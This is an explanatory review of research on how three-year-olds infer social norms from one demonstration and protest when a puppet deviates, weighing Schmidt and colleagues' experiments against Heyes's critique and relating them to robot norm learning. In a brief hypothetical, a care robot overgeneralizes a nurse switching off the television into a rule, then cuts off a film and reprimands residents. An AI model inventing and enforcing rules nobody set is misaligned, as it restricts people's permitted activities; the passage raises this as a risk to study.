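# Children's learning of norms from single demonstrations as a model for robot norm learning

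## Norms, single demonstrations and how children's norms are measured

Children learn many of their community's rules by watching other people, sometimes from a single demonstration. A three-year-old who has seen an adult perform an arbitrary action once may treat it as the way the thing has to be done, and object when someone does it differently. Developmental psychologists study this tendency to understand how people come to live by shared rules. Some robotics and AI researchers want machines to have a version of it, because a machine that works among people also has to learn unwritten rules.

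*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic experiment, which was run in German daycare centers. An adult searches in a bag and takes out an object, then a piece of wood with a long flat end, laughing at each. She holds the wood horizontally and pushes the object forward with the flat end. A hand puppet called Max is asleep during this. The child then gets a turn with the object and the wood. Max wakes up, lays the wood on top of the object and pushes it forward that way, with much the same result. Some children don't object. Others tell him "Not like this!" or even "You should not do it this way!", although nobody has told them that there is a right way.

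### Norms, habits, wishes and orders

A norm is a rule about what members of a group must, may or must not do, as distinct from what they happen to do. It need not be written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) includes both rules against theft and rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation, and adds that social pressure typically keeps such rules in place. Part of that pressure consists of sanctions, which are visible negative responses to violations, such as rebukes or penalties.

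A norm differs from a regularity in that deviating from it is wrong. People don't wear blue jeans to bed or to funerals, but only wearing them to a funeral breaks a norm. *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (Schmidt and Tomasello, 2012) uses this pair of cases and reports that preschool children already tell them apart.

If the woman with the stick simply prefers pushing things with the flat end, that gives Max no reason to do the same. An adult who tells a child to "use the flat end" does give a reason, but only to that child, and perhaps only for that afternoon. Schmidt and colleagues think that for roughly their first three years children notice only such personal demands, mostly from parents, and that from about age three they begin to treat some demands as applying to anyone who takes part in the activity. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013), in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, call this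 property agent-neutrality, meaning that I may criticize you by the same rule I follow.

A norm that applies to "anyone" still has limits. For example, picking up the ball is a mistake in soccer but fine in handball. The scope of a norm is the set of people, places, objects and occasions to which it applies, and a newcomer has to learn the scope along with the rule.

Norms about sticks are conventional, which means that the group could just as well have settled on different ones, while moral norms, on the usual account, are not arbitrary in this way. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test for the difference in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail. A child hears about a transgression, such as one child hitting another or a child wearing pajamas to school. The experimenter asks whether it was wrong, whether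 it would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time, and why. By age four, most children said that hitting would be wrong even if the principal allowed it, because it hurts, but that wearing pajamas was wrong only as long as the school had a rule against it. Critics, including Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt, objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of transgressions as moral, so where the line falls remains in dispute.

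The stick scene is clearly conventional wherever that line is drawn, which makes it hard for a learner. On Turiel's account, a child can see for herself that hitting is wrong because it hurts the victim. No one is hurt when Max lays the wood on top of the object, so if there is a rule, the child can learn it only from the woman's one push.

### What one push leaves open

A single demonstration is one performance of an action by one person, seen once by the learner. Here are some conclusions that a child could draw from the push without contradicting anything she saw:

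- People must push this object with this particular stick, flat end first.
- People must push it with the flat end of any stick that will do the job.
- This woman must do it that way, and everyone else may do as they like.
- Everyone who handles these things must do it that way.
- The rule holds only here, at this table or in this daycare center.
- There is no rule at all. She pushed it like that because she felt like it.

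Most of these answer different questions, so they can be combined. Two choices about the stick, two about the people and two about the place make eight possible rules, and the absence of a rule is a ninth possibility. This count leaves out other possibilities, such as a rule that holds only on certain days, or one about how to hold wood rather than about pushing.

The evidence fits several hypotheses, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. More demonstrations would help. A second woman pushing the same way would count against the idea that the rule binds only the first, and someone using a different stick would count against the idea that this one is special. A learner who has seen only one demonstration can't make these comparisons, so its conclusion depends heavily on its priors, meaning how probable it considered each hypothesis beforehand. Rakoczy and Schmidt list the problem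 among their field's open questions. They write that psychologists know a fair amount about how children infer causes from a few observations, but not whether children infer rules through the same mechanisms.

One-shot norm learning means acquiring a norm from one demonstration, one correction or one stated rule. The corresponding error is overgeneralization, which means either inferring a norm that does not exist or giving a real norm too wide a scope. If the woman was only fooling around, a child who objects to Max has inferred a norm that does not exist. If the daycare center does have a rule about its stick, a child who enforces it at home has given it too wide a scope.

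### The protest method

Two- and three-year-olds cannot reliably answer interview questions like Turiel's, so psychologists needed another way to measure their grasp of norms. Imitation alone is not enough evidence, because a child who copies the flat-end push may think it is the right way or may only be doing what she just saw. Even a child who expects other people to push that way may only have noticed what people usually do.

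Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, studied how children respond when someone else does an action incorrectly. An adult shows the child an action, a puppet then acts differently, and the experimenters film the child and code what she says and does. They count spontaneous objections, corrections and teaching as protest.

Their first study tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. Each child began with three warm-up tasks in which Max fumbled something practical, such as forgetting a tool he needed, so that the child got used to him and learned that stepping in was allowed. Four test tasks followed, two experimental and two control. One used an invented game called "daxing". The adult had a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together into a bat. She got the block into the gutter in two ways,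 by pushing it with the bat and by tilting the board. In the experimental condition she called the bat shot "daxing" and treated the tilt as an accidental mistake. In the control condition she presented both as things one could do and named neither. After the child's turn, Max came in, announced either "I'm gonna dax now!" or "I'm gonna show you something!", and tilted the board twice.

Max did the same thing in both conditions, but it was a mistake in only one of them. The coders separated normative protest, which used the vocabulary of rules ("No! It does not go like this!"), from imperative protest, which only told Max what to do ("Take the stick!"). The three-year-olds produced reliably more normative protest when the tilt was a mistake than when it was not (t(23) = 3.32, p < .01, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce). The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference (t(23) = 1.14).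 When the researchers counted both kinds together, children protested more in the experimental condition, and the effect no longer depended on age.

The children in the control condition had never learned a rule, which leaves another possible explanation for the result. A second study ruled this out by teaching 24 three-year-olds the same game. A two-colored block served as a die, and a player could post a block through a matching hole in a Styrofoam wall only when blue came up. Max then announced either that he would dax as well or that he would rather build, and in both cases he ignored the game and built with the blocks. Three-year-olds protested far more when he had claimed to be playing, on both the strict count of normative protest (t(23) = 4.73) and the looser one (t(23) = 7.40). A simplified version with 24 two-year-olds gave a weaker result in the same direction (t(23) = 2.63), though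 the children used so little rule vocabulary that only the looser count was possible.

### What protest is evidence of

To argue that protest shows a grasp of norms, researchers rule out other explanations. A child who disliked tilting or building would have objected in both conditions. A child who routinely corrected anyone who departed from what the adult did would have objected to both of Max's announcements in the second study. Schmidt and Tomasello also point to sentences such as "It doesn't work like that. You have to do it like this", which state how anyone has to do the thing, not what the speaker wants. Max's mistake did not affect the child, so objecting to it was third-party enforcement, which neither copying nor self-interest explains very well.

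The children may only have been imitating parents who correct people. Schmidt and Tomasello reply that a child who carries a parent's objection over to a new game has to understand that the parent was objecting to the breach of a rule, not to one particular movement. A skeptic might accept this argument and still question how much understanding the child needs.

Another possibility is that the children objected because Max said he would dax and then didn't. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, marked the game by location instead of by an announcement. In one place, familiar objects had their ordinary use, and in another they had a special use as part of a game. According to Schmidt and Tomasello, the results were the same. Three-year-olds can evidently understand that a rule applies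 only in a certain place, at least when an adult has set up the two places for them.

Games may also be a poor stand-in for social norms in general. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so these studies provide only limited evidence about how children come to understand such norms. The objection has some merit, because someone who breaks a defining rule, such as by moving a pawn backward in chess, is no longer playing the game. Someone who wears a tattered T-shirt to a funeral breaks a norm but is still attending the funeral. A child who tells Max that he isn't daxing might be correcting his use of a word. The stick scene is less open to this reading, because the adult never names what she does and Max never claims to be doing it.

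Silence is harder to interpret than protest. Children who stepped in more often during the 2008 warm-up also protested more in the test (r = .46, or .32 after controlling for age), so some quiet children may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to mention it. Protest is also weak evidence of how broadly children apply the rule, because Max uses the same stick on the same object in the same room. A child who objects has evidently decided that there is a rule and that it applies to more people than the woman who pushed, but she may or may not think that it covers other sticks and rooms.

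Daxing was also not a case of one-shot learning, because the adult named the action and marked the alternative as a mistake, and the child had a turn before Max arrived. The 2008 experiments established the measure. The 2016 experiments, which used no game and no name for the action, applied it to something close to a bare single demonstration.

### Why robot builders want this

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can work out a community's hidden rules, begins with a new employee's first day at a care home. She has to find out where she can walk without disturbing residents, when she may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. None of these rules are written down, and her colleagues expect her to learn them reasonably quickly from what others do and from occasional disapproving looks. A care robot in the same common room would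 face the same task, with the added difficulty that most of what it must not do is physically easy. It could work out from a floor plan which routes are open, but not which ones the residents would mind it using.

Programmers cannot supply such rules in advance, because they differ from one home to the next and change when the residents do. Learning by trial and error is also a poor fit, because every error affects someone, who may be frail. A robot that learned only from open correction would miss much of what people objected to, because they often don't say so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when study participants record how they respond to norm violations in daily life, direct confrontation is rare, and gossip and avoidance are more common. A robot that could learn the right rule from watching a nurse do something once is therefore appealing.

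The robot could also get the rule wrong. Suppose it sees a nurse switch off the television at nine. The home may have a nine o'clock rule, for that room or for every room, or the nurse may have had a headache. If the nurse just had a headache but the robot infers a general rule, it will cut off a film the next evening and, if it enforces norms as three-year-olds do, reprimand whoever turns the television back on. If there is a rule and the robot infers nothing, it will leave the television on and keep people awake.

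Two questions follow for both the child with the stick and the robot. What must a learner assume before it can learn a norm from one demonstration? And who is harmed, and how, when the learner infers a norm that does not exist or is too broad?

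## Three-year-olds who turned one odd action into a rule

Until 2016, researchers who studied children's protest had always given the children some hint that there was a right way to act. An adult named the game, said "This is how it's done", or picked up a tool obviously made for a purpose. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, dropped the rule language but kept the purpose-made objects. In two experiments in 2016, Schmidt and colleagues tried to remove the remaining hints to see whether children would still find a rule.

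### One movement, three demonstrations

The first experiment had 48 children aged 36 to 40 months. Schmidt and colleagues chose that age because three is the youngest age at which children regularly use words like "must" and "wrong" when someone seems to break a rule. They assigned 16 children at random to each of three versions of the demonstration, and each child did four tasks. One was the push with the flat end. In the others, the adult pulled an object toward herself with a hook, slid one forward with a tool stuck into its opening, or hit one so that it moved.

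In the pedagogical version, the adult who had been playing with the child made eye contact, said "Look!" and then did the action at the child's own table. In the intentional version, a stranger sat writing at a second table about 45 centimeters away. She rummaged in her bag, did the action without looking at the child and went back to writing. In the accidental version, the same stranger also rummaged in her bag, but she was looking elsewhere when she moved the object, and she said "Oops!" The movement and its result were the same in all three versions.

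Each child had watched Max fall asleep beforehand, so any child who corrected him was holding him to something he had never seen. After the child's own turn, Max woke up, asked for the things, said only "Now I have that!" and moved the object by his other method, humming. The adult had turned away to write, so she was not visibly waiting for the child to speak.

In the first experiment, the adult took the objects out of her own bag, which still hinted that she might have brought them for a purpose. The researchers removed this hint in a second experiment, with 48 new children, by making the adult appear to find the objects by accident. On entering the room, she found junk lying on the child's chair ("Huh, what kind of stuff is that?!"), looked around, spotted a trash bag and threw the junk in. After the warm-up, she announced that she had nothing else with her. Then either she or the stranger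 took the junk back out of the trash and did something with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell with a piece of wood or hitting crumpled paper with a tattered piece of fabric.

### What the researchers counted as protest

Schmidt and colleagues counted four kinds of behavior. The first two were normative protest and imperative protest, as in the daxing study, with "Not like this!" counted as imperative. The third was teaching without rule words, in which the child repeated the adult's action for Max and said "Like this!" The fourth was tattling, in which the child told the adult "He does it differently!" Children earned one point for each task in which they did any of these at least once, for a total score from 0 to 4.

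Children got no point for vaguer reactions, such as only saying "No!" or saying "Take it!" without making clear what Max should take. A second observer, who did not know the hypotheses or which version a child had seen, also coded a quarter of the sessions and agreed closely with the first (κ = .89 and .83 in the two experiments, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The 2016 scoring was strict about vagueness, but it combined all four kinds, so a child who showed Max the adult's method counted the same as one who told him what he should do. The article gives no separate totals, so readers can't tell how many children spoke of a rule.

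### How often they protested

| Demonstration | Mean score out of 4 (standard deviation) | Tasks with protest | Children who protested at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, pedagogical | 1.56 (1.55) | 25 of 64 (39%) | 9 to 12 of 16 |
| Experiment 1, intentional | 1.13 (1.45) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 7 or 8 of 16 |
| Experiment 1, accidental | 0.38 (0.81) | 6 of 64 (9%) | 3 or 4 of 16 |
| Experiment 2, pedagogical | 0.94 (1.12) | 15 of 64 (23%) | 7 to 10 of 16 |
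| Experiment 2, intentional | 0.81 (1.17) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 6 to 8 of 16 |
| Experiment 2, accidental | 0.19 (0.40) | 3 of 64 (5%) | 3 of 16 |

Schmidt and colleagues published the means and standard deviations. The other two columns follow from them by arithmetic, because only a few combinations of whole-number scores among 16 children produce those values. (The researchers dropped one task in each experiment, so a percentage may be off by a point or so.)

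Across both experiments, children protested in 71 of 256 tasks (28 percent) after a deliberate demonstration and in 9 of 128 (7 percent) after an accident. But they did not object to Max's method in nearly three quarters of the tasks that followed a deliberate demonstration. Between 26 and 35 of the 64 children who saw deliberate demonstrations never protested, so the article's title, in which young children see a single action and infer a social norm, describes roughly half of them.

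The main statistical test compared the two deliberate versions combined with the accidental one. The difference was significant in both experiments (F(1, 45) = 5.67, p = .022, and F(1, 45) = 5.41, p = .025), and the effect was medium by the usual convention (r = .33 both times). Protest did not rise or fall over the four tasks, so the children apparently did not get into the habit of correcting Max during the session.

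The stranger's deliberate action matters most for judging what one bare demonstration can teach, because nobody addressed the child. The main test does not isolate it. A t-test on just the intentional and accidental groups, calculated from the published figures, gives t ≈ 1.8 in the first experiment and t ≈ 2.0 in the second, with p between .05 and .10 each time. These values are only a rough guide, because scores this skewed do not suit a t-test very well. Two results in the same direction are stronger evidence than either alone, but the evidence is still weaker for the stranger's action than for the two deliberate versions pooled.

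Schmidt and colleagues also report that protest "did not differ" between the pedagogical and intentional versions. With 16 children in each group, they were unlikely to detect anything but a large difference. In the first experiment, their model estimates that children who watched the stranger protested at about 0.72 times the rate of children who had a demonstration made for them. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio, after conversion, runs from about 0.3 to 1.75 in the first experiment and from about 0.3 to 2.2 in the second. The data are therefore compatible with eye contact and "Look!" either tripling the rate of protest or lowering it. Other experiments from the same group suggest that such cues do strengthen the inference.

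The objects may also have affected how much children protested. In the first experiment, each child saw both manufactured and natural tools, such as a branch with a hook-like end, and children protested more over the manufactured ones (p = .034). In the second, where all the objects were junk, protest did not differ reliably between natural and manufactured items. Protest after deliberate demonstrations fell from 43 tasks in the first experiment to 28 in the second. These were different children and the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the bag and the well-made tools had prompted some of the protest in the first experiment.

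### What the silent children may have thought

Schmidt and colleagues call the protest rates "rather low". They attribute some of the silence to shyness, as in 2008, and note that studies in which adults did state a rule sometimes found no higher rates. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, likewise treat spontaneous enforcement as very good evidence that a child grasps a norm, but silence as inconclusive.

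Evidence from a different setting supports them. Kim, Decety and colleagues (2021), in *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, had preschoolers, on average four and a half years old, watch an adult rip a page out of a library book, which the children almost certainly knew was wrong. Only 16 of 46 children protested, and half of those only hinted at an objection. Of the 30 who kept quiet, 17 looked uncomfortable or angry, and 12 told a research assistant afterward. Since about two thirds of these older children said nothing when an adult damaged a library book, we can infer very little from a younger child's silence about a snail shell.

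This shows that many more children in the 2016 study could have inferred a rule than protested, but not that they did. A child who thought Max's way was fine would also have said nothing.

The warm-up also affects the rates. As in 2008, Max began by fumbling some practical tasks, but this time the researchers excluded any child who did not help or correct him at least once, which removed three children from each experiment. This was reasonable, because a child who won't correct an obvious mistake reveals little by staying quiet later. But the percentages then describe only children who had already helped or corrected Max and had just learned that he was rather incompetent. Schmidt and colleagues reply that a general habit of correcting Max would have raised protest equally in all three versions. That supports the comparison between versions, but the absolute rates might still be lower with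 a puppet who had never blundered.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No other laboratory appears to have published an attempt to replicate the two experiments directly. The second experiment partly repeats the first, with new children and fewer hints, but the same team ran it. Both main results have p-values between .02 and .03, which is respectable for two small samples but not strong evidence. Schmidt and colleagues set the sample size in advance and put their materials online, so repeating the work with several times as many children would be straightforward.

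The nearest later evidence is *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously* (Wolf, Iva and colleagues, 2026), which reports that three-year-olds also protest when a puppet departs from a way of playing that the children invented themselves. It supports the general tendency, but it doesn't test what a child learns from watching an adult once, and it isn't fully independent evidence because Michael Tomasello is an author of both works. *Is children's norm learning rational?* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2021) combined 40 effects from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 and found that, if anything, children lean toward assuming that a new norm applies to everyone. But it examined how widely children apply a norm, not whether a three-year-old would infer one from watching a stranger handle junk.

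### From "is" to "ought"

Schmidt and colleagues describe the children as leaping from "is" to "ought", an inference that philosophers since David Hume have regarded as a mistake. The children saw an adult do something once, for no visible reason, and concluded that one has to do it that way. The researchers call this readiness to see a norm where nothing indicates one "promiscuous normativity", after an older phrase for children's habit of seeing purposes everywhere, even in natural things.

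Children don't treat everything people do on purpose as a rule. The researchers think the tendency appears when an action is deliberate and arbitrary and seems to be its own goal. A woman who reaches for a cup wants a drink, which explains the reach. But pushing a snail shell across a table with a piece of wood has no obvious purpose, so a child looking for a reason might settle on "that's how it's done".

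This account requires the child to have something like a rule in mind, and Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) had already questioned whether protest can show that. In *Young children's protest*, they argued that children in the earlier game studies might have objected because Max disobeyed an adult, because he seemed unable to follow the rule, or because he didn't do what he had said he would do. The 2016 design rules out the third explanation, since Max promised nothing. It also weakens the first, because the stranger was busy writing and gave no order to disobey. A version of the second is still possible, because Max had been asleep and had just fumbled two easy tasks. A kind child might have wanted to show him something he had missed, without thinking that he was obliged to do it.

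### Heyes's objection

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, offers a more radical alternative in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023). She argues that much of what looks like early norm enforcement comes from ordinary learning processes that humans share with rats and birds, and that children learn to think in explicit rules later, mostly from the people around them. Her opponents hold that humans evolved psychological mechanisms specifically for norms. Their evidence includes three-year-olds who correct a puppet, so Heyes has to explain those corrections another way.

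In Heyes's account, the child has just seen the adult do something with an object and expects to see it again, but Max does something else. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and this kind of surprise, which psychologists call a prediction error, tends to be unpleasant. Copying adults has also often brought the child approval, so a departure from the adult's action feels like a threat to that reward. The child then tries to bring back the familiar action. Heyes suggests that by this age some children have discovered that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" are "pushy words", which tend to make other people change what they are doing. A child can use these words for that effect without thinking about what the group expects.

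Heyes also thinks it unlikely that the children were expressing a norm, given how little they had seen. They saw the behavior "once, by one person in one context, and without affirmation", so they had no evidence that it was common or that anyone approved of it. If they were expressing a norm, she writes, their normativity would be "perverted rather than 'promiscuous'", because it would be unconnected to anything that norms are about.

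This last argument is weaker than it looks. Schmidt and colleagues agree that the children had no evidence of a norm, and they designed the second experiment to make sure of it. They think the children inferred one anyway. People do draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence, and three-year-olds do it a great deal, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out an inference. But if the children did infer a norm, most of it must have come from an assumption they already held about what adults' deliberate actions usually mean.

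Heyes's argument about "pushy words" is better, but the coding weakens it a little. A child who only shouted "No!" scored nothing, so the crudest way of pushing Max could not have produced the results. "Not like this!" and "You must" did score, and Heyes could say that these are also ways of pushing him. Tattling fits her account less well, because "He does it differently!" is addressed to the adult and does not push Max unless the child has learned that adults will do it for her. The article does not say how often each kind of protest occurred, so there are no numbers to help settle this part of the dispute.

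### What the accident rules out

The accidental demonstration is the strongest evidence against Heyes, because the child saw the same movement, with the same result, as recently as in the deliberate one. Heyes holds that the processes behind simple enforcement register only how often and how recently something has happened in similar circumstances. If so, children should have found Max's method just as unfamiliar after "Oops!" as after a deliberate push, and should have protested about as much. They protested about a quarter as much, which familiarity alone cannot explain.

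The rest of Heyes's account can explain this if we add some assumptions. A child who sees someone do something on purpose may well expect the next person to do it too, whereas nobody expects a slip to be repeated. Max's method would then violate an expectation only after the deliberate versions, and that expectation would be about what people *will* do, not what they ought to do. Approval could work in a similar way. Heyes writes that children learn to copy adults who act without hesitation, presumably because copying such adults has benefited them, and this would exclude the fumbling stranger.

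"Oops!" signals both that an action was unintended and that something went wrong. Each gives the child a reason not to treat the action as correct, and the experiments do not separate the two.

Children's greater protest in the deliberate versions might also owe something to their own practice. After each demonstration, the child had a turn with the objects before Max did. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) note that even children under two imitate deliberate actions more often than accidental ones. If the three-year-olds did the same, those in the deliberate versions would often have performed the adult's action themselves just before Max did something different, while the others mostly would not have. The 2016 article gives no figures for what children did on their turns, so readers can't check this. Li and her coauthors, one of whom also worked on the 2016 experiments, concede more generally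 that earlier studies did not completely rule out other motives for performing conventional actions.

Heyes's account also has a gap. It explains fairly well why a child would copy the adult, since copying earns the child approval. It is less clear why the child should expect to lose anything when Max fails to copy, because the approval at stake would be Max's, and the adult who might give it has turned her back. Heyes can reply that the child has come to associate a warm feeling with the action itself, and so enjoys seeing anyone do it. That is possible, but it is an extra assumption, which isn't needed if the child thinks the rule applies to Max as well.

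Brain recordings do not settle the matter either, although Heyes cites some in her favor. Kim and colleagues recorded electrical activity at the scalp while the children from the library-book study looked at cartoons of characters helping or harming each other. Children who had protested differed from the others in an early response, between 150 and 350 milliseconds after the picture appeared (p = .018), which is too soon for much deliberation. But the two groups also differed in a later response, between 400 and 600 milliseconds (p = .045). The children had also probably known for years that tearing up a library book breaks a rule, and a quick reaction to a familiar wrong is weak evidence of how a younger child processes a strange action seen only once.

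### Infants who expect conformity to be welcome

If norm understanding begins only at three, infants should show no sign of it. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) tested 11-month-olds, who are too young to protest in words. The study showed them animated stories and measured their pupils, which widen at surprising events.

In each story one character did something arbitrary, such as knocking two balls together. A second character did the same, and the first greeted it with a happy face and a "hey" sound. Then a third character either did the same or did something different, such as throwing the balls in the air. The pair either welcomed it or made an angry noise and turned away. The two actions and two responses made four kinds of story. If infants simply react to new things, their pupils should widen most when the third character does something new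 and gets an angry response, since neither has appeared before. If they expect those who conform to be welcome, their pupils should widen when the pair rejects a character who conformed or welcomes one who didn't.

The results matched the second pattern. In 29 infants, the combination of action and response had a significant effect on pupil size (F(1, 28) = 6.17, p = .019), but neither had a detectable effect on its own. Köster and Hepach split the sample in two and found an effect of similar size in each half.

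There are several reasons for caution. The researchers predicted that infants would look longer at the surprising outcomes, but they did not (p = .257). The researchers also excluded another 15 infants because their eye-tracking data were too poor. They had preregistered their plan but lengthened the baseline for the pupil measurements from half a second to two seconds, because the shorter one left too few usable trials. Using objects that moved by themselves, they also tested whether infants merely expect happy faces after any consistent event. They found no such effect, but only 19 infants contributed, with one trial of each kind, so the test could easily have missed one. Research on infants' social evaluation also has a mixed record. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* recounts that the multi-laboratory project ManyBabies failed to reproduce a well-known preference for helpful characters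 that several earlier replications had found.

Even if the result holds, it may not show that infants understand norms. Köster and Hepach interpret it as an implicit understanding of norms that comes before protest. They acknowledge that infants might instead have a descriptive expectation that links acting alike with being welcomed, or might have seen the reactions as simple liking and disliking. Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that pupil and looking measures alone can't distinguish an expectation about what will happen from one about what ought to happen. They seem right, because an infant who has only noticed that copying gets a warm reception would be surprised by the same stories as an infant who understands a norm.

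On balance, the study supports Heyes's view slightly more than her opponents'. Her explanation of protest requires that children associate approval with matching other people's behavior, and the study is evidence that they do so two years before the age at which the stick experiments begin. Eleven months of smiles and frowns give infants plenty of time to learn this association, though the study does not show that they learn it. The study is less informative about single demonstrations, because the infants saw two characters do the same thing and saw the first one approve, which is much more information than the children with the snail shell had.

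### Experiments that could decide

Heyes proposes tests to distinguish her account from the rule-based one. In one, experimenters would make Max's method as familiar to the child as the adult's. Protest should then fade if familiarity drives it, but not if children are following a rule. In another, they would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. On her account, the children should then protest when Max *copies* the adult. She also suggests rewarding children for copying people who seem careless with objects, to see whether they learn this as readily as copying anyone else. Nobody had run these experiments when she wrote.

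These experiments would be harder to interpret than she allows. The easiest way to make the second method familiar is to let the child watch someone use it, but a child who sees an adult deliberately use both methods also learns that both are acceptable. Someone who believes children infer rules would therefore predict less protest too. The child would have to become familiar with the second method without learning that it is acceptable, for example by watching a string of accidents or a machine that moves the object. The reward experiment has a similar flaw. If an adult hands out the rewards, a child could reasonably conclude that the game is to do the opposite of the demonstration, and then hold Max to that rule.

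## What makes children infer a norm more or less strongly, and for whom

Three-year-olds protest more after some demonstrations than after others, and they hold some people to a rule but not others. This is true whether their protest comes from a grasp of rules or from the simpler learning that Heyes describes. In the 2016 experiments, children learned much less from an act marked as a slip by "Oops!" than from a deliberate one. Several experiments have also tested which differences between deliberate acts matter to children.

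### An adult who seems to know the objects

*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011) was the forerunner of those experiments. In it, 64 children aged 34 to 38 months watched an adult do four odd things with specially made toys. In one task, he used a suction cup to push a building block across a Styrofoam board until it fell into a gutter. Max slept through this, and on his turn he lifted the board so that the block slid into the gutter. The adult never named the action or mentioned a right way to do it.

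Half the children saw an adult who seemed to know the objects. He took them out of his own box, started right away and raised a finger as he worked. The other half saw an adult who came upon an unfamiliar box, asked "Huh, what's that?", put a finger to his chin and shrugged after each step, as if he were making the action up, though he performed it equally well. Within each half, the adult addressed 16 of the children by name and made eye contact with them. For the other 16, a stranger gave the same demonstration at a separate table without looking at anyone.

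Children protested in 2.47 of the 4 tasks on average when the adult seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising (F(1, 60) = 15.95, p < .001). In the first case 29 of 32 children protested at least once, compared with 17 of 32 in the second. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no detectable difference (F(1, 60) = 0.01, p = .93). This null result is more informative than the similar one from 2016 because it compares two groups of 32 children. The published standard deviations imply that addressing the child raised or lowered protest by at most about two thirds of a task, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of teaching, but probably not one as large as the effect of familiarity.

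The result counts against a strong version of natural pedagogy, a theory proposed by Gergely Csibra and György Gergely. The theory holds that eye contact and hearing their own name lead children to take what follows as general knowledge about a whole kind of thing. If children needed such cues to see a rule, those who watched the stranger should have protested less. A defender could answer that a man who does something odd with toys half a meter from a child is performing for the child, even if he never looks up. The researchers considered this reply and pointed out that eye contact and names are the main cues the theory's proponents had discussed.

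Familiarity might matter because an adult who knows at once what to do with a strange object has presumably done it before, and a child might conclude that this is what people do with it. But the adult could also have a private habit, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the children thought he was following a convention. The two performances also differed in several ways at once. The knowledgeable adult owned the box, looked confident and seemed to have a plan, while the other one shrugged. A shrug can suggest that another way would work just as well.

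The 2016 article leaves open whether children protest only because Max departs from what they have just done themselves. The 2011 data also help answer this question. Children fully copied the adult in an average of 2.56 of the 4 tasks when he seemed to know the objects and 1.75 when he didn't, so practice could explain part of the gap in protest. It can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained when the researchers compared tasks in which children had copied the same amount. When children had copied the whole action, they protested on average in 70 percent of tasks after the knowledgeable adult and 42 percent after the improviser. When they had copied only part of it, the figures were 48 and 16 percent.

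It may still be part of the explanation. Children protested in only one of the 20 tasks in which they had not copied the adult at all. Perhaps these children had inferred no rule, and so neither copied nor objected. Or perhaps children have to perform an action themselves before they will defend it. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the children chose for themselves whether to copy.

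Signs of an established use may also explain why children protested much more often after the knowledgeable adult in the 2011 study (in 62 percent of tasks) than after the deliberate actions in the 2016 study. After the improviser in the 2011 study, they protested in 28 percent of tasks, about the same rate as in 2016. But the 2011 scoring also counted as protest pointing at the piece Max had left out or handing it to him, so the two studies' rates are not strictly comparable.

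### What teaching adds

Teaching might affect how long a child keeps objecting, even if it doesn't affect whether she objects. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, tested this with 48 three-year-olds and five puppets.

Each child saw two actions, such as using a hook to lift a small bell into a can. In the teaching version, an adult who had already played with the child looked at her, called her by name, said "Look!" and finished with "Great!" In the other version, a stranger performed the action for herself at a separate table. Both adults named the action as they did it ("Now I'm daxing"), so both demonstrations gave the child more cues than those of 2016. After the child's own turn, a polar bear puppet woke up and used a different method, such as turning the can over and covering the bell with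 it. A rabbit, a cat, a cow and a mouse then took turns while the others slept, and all used the polar bear's method. Each puppet gave the child more evidence that nobody else did it the adult's way.

As predicted, teaching made no difference with the first puppet and increased rule-based protest with the second. With the second puppet, children in the teaching version used the language of rules in an average of 0.42 out of 2 tasks, compared with 0.13 for the other children (p = .038). Protest without rule words hardly differed (0.58 and 0.54). From the third puppet on, the two versions no longer differed reliably.

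Teaching can strengthen an inference even when the inference doesn't require it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a child objects as long as she thinks a rule more likely than not. She puts the odds of a rule at 3 to 1 after watching a stranger, and at 9 to 1 after a lesson. She then watches several puppets do it differently, and after each one her odds fall to a quarter of what they were. She objects to the first puppet with or without the lesson. By the time the second puppet acts, the odds are 0.75 to 1 without the lesson and 2.25 to 1 with it, so she objects only if she had the lesson. By the third puppet, the odds are below even in both cases, so she doesn't object. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Butler and colleagues found.

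The evidence for that pattern is thin, though. If the researchers split the children evenly, the published averages and standard deviations fit only one set of scores, in which seven of 24 children in the teaching version and two of 24 in the other objected to the second puppet in the language of rules. A two-sided rank test on those scores gives p ≈ .07, so the published .038 may be one-sided. A separate model comparing the two kinds of protest gives stronger support (p = .016), but it relies on the same few children. The children had also played with the teaching adult, and a child might defend a playmate's way of doing things longer than a stranger's.

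Still, the finding agrees with earlier work on how children learn about objects. Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman showed preschoolers a new property of an object, then gave them identical objects that lacked it. Most children expected the new objects to have the property, whether or not an adult had taught it to them, but those who had been taught kept trying for longer to make them work.

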